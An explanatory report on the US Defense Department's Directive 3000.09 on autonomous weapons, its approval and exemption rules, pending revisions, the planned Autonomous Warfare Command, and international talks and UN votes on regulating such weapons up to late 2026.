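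For most learned systems, engineers retrain the model in a laboratory, freeze it and send out a copy. A weapon that kept learning in the field would be much harder to approve. After a week, 100 drones could be running 100 different versions of the model, none of which testers and lawyers had examined. The directive does not expressly forbid learning in the field, but it requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms change so substantially that they fall outside the original approval. It does not say how much change is substantial. A practical compromise would be to let the weapon collect data during a mission and retrain it afterwards, when people could test the result.

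### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) emphasises that Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard than human control of each shot. A commander might meet it by choosing the area, time and target type well.

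A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input from an operator. A drone with no link can only break off. Operators need a display they can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, that there is a plan for realistic tests, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy,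 the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman check the test results, the training and the final legal review.

Four kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode intended for selecting their own targets.
- Supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people.
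- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, with the same restriction to materiel.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming a drone's electronics.

A sentry gun that selects people by itself would therefore need the review. An air defence system like Patriot probably would not, although Patriot killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The exemption depends on the weapon's purpose and supervision, not its safety record. Exempt weapons must still pass ordinary testing and a legal review, and a commander needs specific approval to use one outside its exempt role.

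The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review would still apply. US law requires the secretary to notify Congress of waivers and of changes to the directive. Notification is a useful check, but it comes after the decision, and the public may never learn of that decision.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. It objected partly because the policy manages these weapons without prohibiting any. A supporter can answer that the United States at least publishes a process that outsiders can criticise, though the department can rewrite that process because it is department policy.

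Recent orders put more pressure on the ordinary reviews. A memo signed on 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also bars a second safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and allows interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Avoiding duplicate paperwork is sensible, but many counter-drone weapons are supervised defences that skip the senior review, so the faster checks may be the only ones they get. Whether a software update counts as a "material change" then becomes very important.

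### Whether the 2023 text still applies

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary until 3 September to update the directive. As of early December 2026, no new version appears to be public, so the January 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can examine. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it.

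The memorandum says that the update should make the department adopt AI deliberately and keep it within the chain of command. That sentence does not mention the older standard of human judgement, but a new directive could still keep it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the update could radically change the American approach. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security uses. Such a range could help with the shortage of realistic trials.

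The definitions are in dispute because they determine which weapons need approval. In July 2026 Tan argued for updating them rather than replacing them. Even a small change to what counts as "selecting" targets could have a large effect. If approving a list of coordinates always counts, a weapon can use a list compiled by software and still be classed as semi-autonomous, so it doesn't need senior review. Requiring the operator to examine each target would make many more systems subject to that review.

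The April 2026 targeting doctrine raises a similar problem because it describes AI that starts an action under human monitoring. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of a Bloomberg report. The 2023 directive would require senior approval for an offensive weapon that selected and attacked targets this way, even with a supervisor present.

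The AI company Anthropic wanted a contract guaranteeing that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to monitor Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use that the Pentagon considered lawful. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Anthropic sued after President Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using its chatbot and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk. The directive's glossary has no category called "fully autonomous", so a contract with that phrase would have to specify whether it covers a supervised ship's gun, a drone with a target lock, or only a weapon that nobody can stop.

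### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

While the rules are under revision, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use such weapons on a larger scale. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 7 January 2027 as the deadline for proposing a commander to the president and 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial working capability.

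The command does not exist yet, and accounts differ on whether creating it requires authority from Congress. Vincent writes that it does. The National Law Review says that the president can establish it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm its commander and the special budget and purchasing powers might need legislation. The accounts may differ partly because creating a headquarters is a separate step from giving it those powers.

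A Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. This could make tests more realistic, because the people who use the weapons know how they fail. It could also create a conflict of interest, because an organisation whose mission is to field drones quickly would help decide whether they are ready. Under the 2023 directive, the Pentagon's separate operational testing office sets standards and evaluates the systems it oversees, and keeping that role would reduce the conflict.

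### What governments want

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule.

The main positions differ over whether existing law is enough and, if it isn't, over how much to forbid.

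| Government or organisation | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Opposes binding rules and favours voluntary commitments |
| Russia | Opposes binding rules |
| China | Has supported a ban on a narrowly defined class of weapons |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Proposed starting negotiations on new rules |
| ICRC | Wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, with limits on the rest |

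Opponents of a new treaty argue that the law of war already forbids the worst outcomes. An attack on a civilian petrol station, for example, is unlawful whether a pilot or a detector selects the target. The ICRC replies that unpredictable effects make existing duties hard to carry out. Its proposal would ban the weapons that make this hardest, while a ship's gun that fires at missiles could stay in use within limits.

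China's position on banning "unacceptable" weapons is narrower than it sounds. Its 2022 working paper listed the features of such a weapon, including the absence of human control throughout its operation, the lack of any way to stop it once started, and the ability to learn beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all the listed features to be banned, adding a working stop button would exempt it.

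Votes at the United Nations show broad support for further rules, although the resolutions are not binding. These go first to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The counts for 2023 to 2025 come from the UN's *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the General Assembly's official record of its full vote, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

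| Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 |
| First Committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 |
| First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 |
| Full General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 |

Support rose by eight votes within a month in 2025, so small differences between years mean little. The list of opponents is more informative. In 2023 Russia opposed the resolution, China abstained and the United States did not vote against it. In October 2026 the five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, with China again not among them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States and Russia had also voted against a broader resolution on military AI in December 2025, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions,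 Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 5 September, before the vote, the 128 countries in the CCW talks agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Government experts had also agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it would be legally binding.

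A five-day review conference in Geneva then had to decide what to do with that work. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. The conference reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

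The compromise gives government experts two years, until 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Governments have not agreed to be bound by it. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the others accepted "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives the word as "elaborate".

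Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. The decision does not rule out a treaty, but under the consensus rule, any of the countries that opposed binding rules in November can block them in 2028.

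Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, and might influence manufacturers and allies that stayed outside. But it would not bind countries that refused to join, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. Members can also leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to do with the mine treaty in 2025 because of the danger from Russia.
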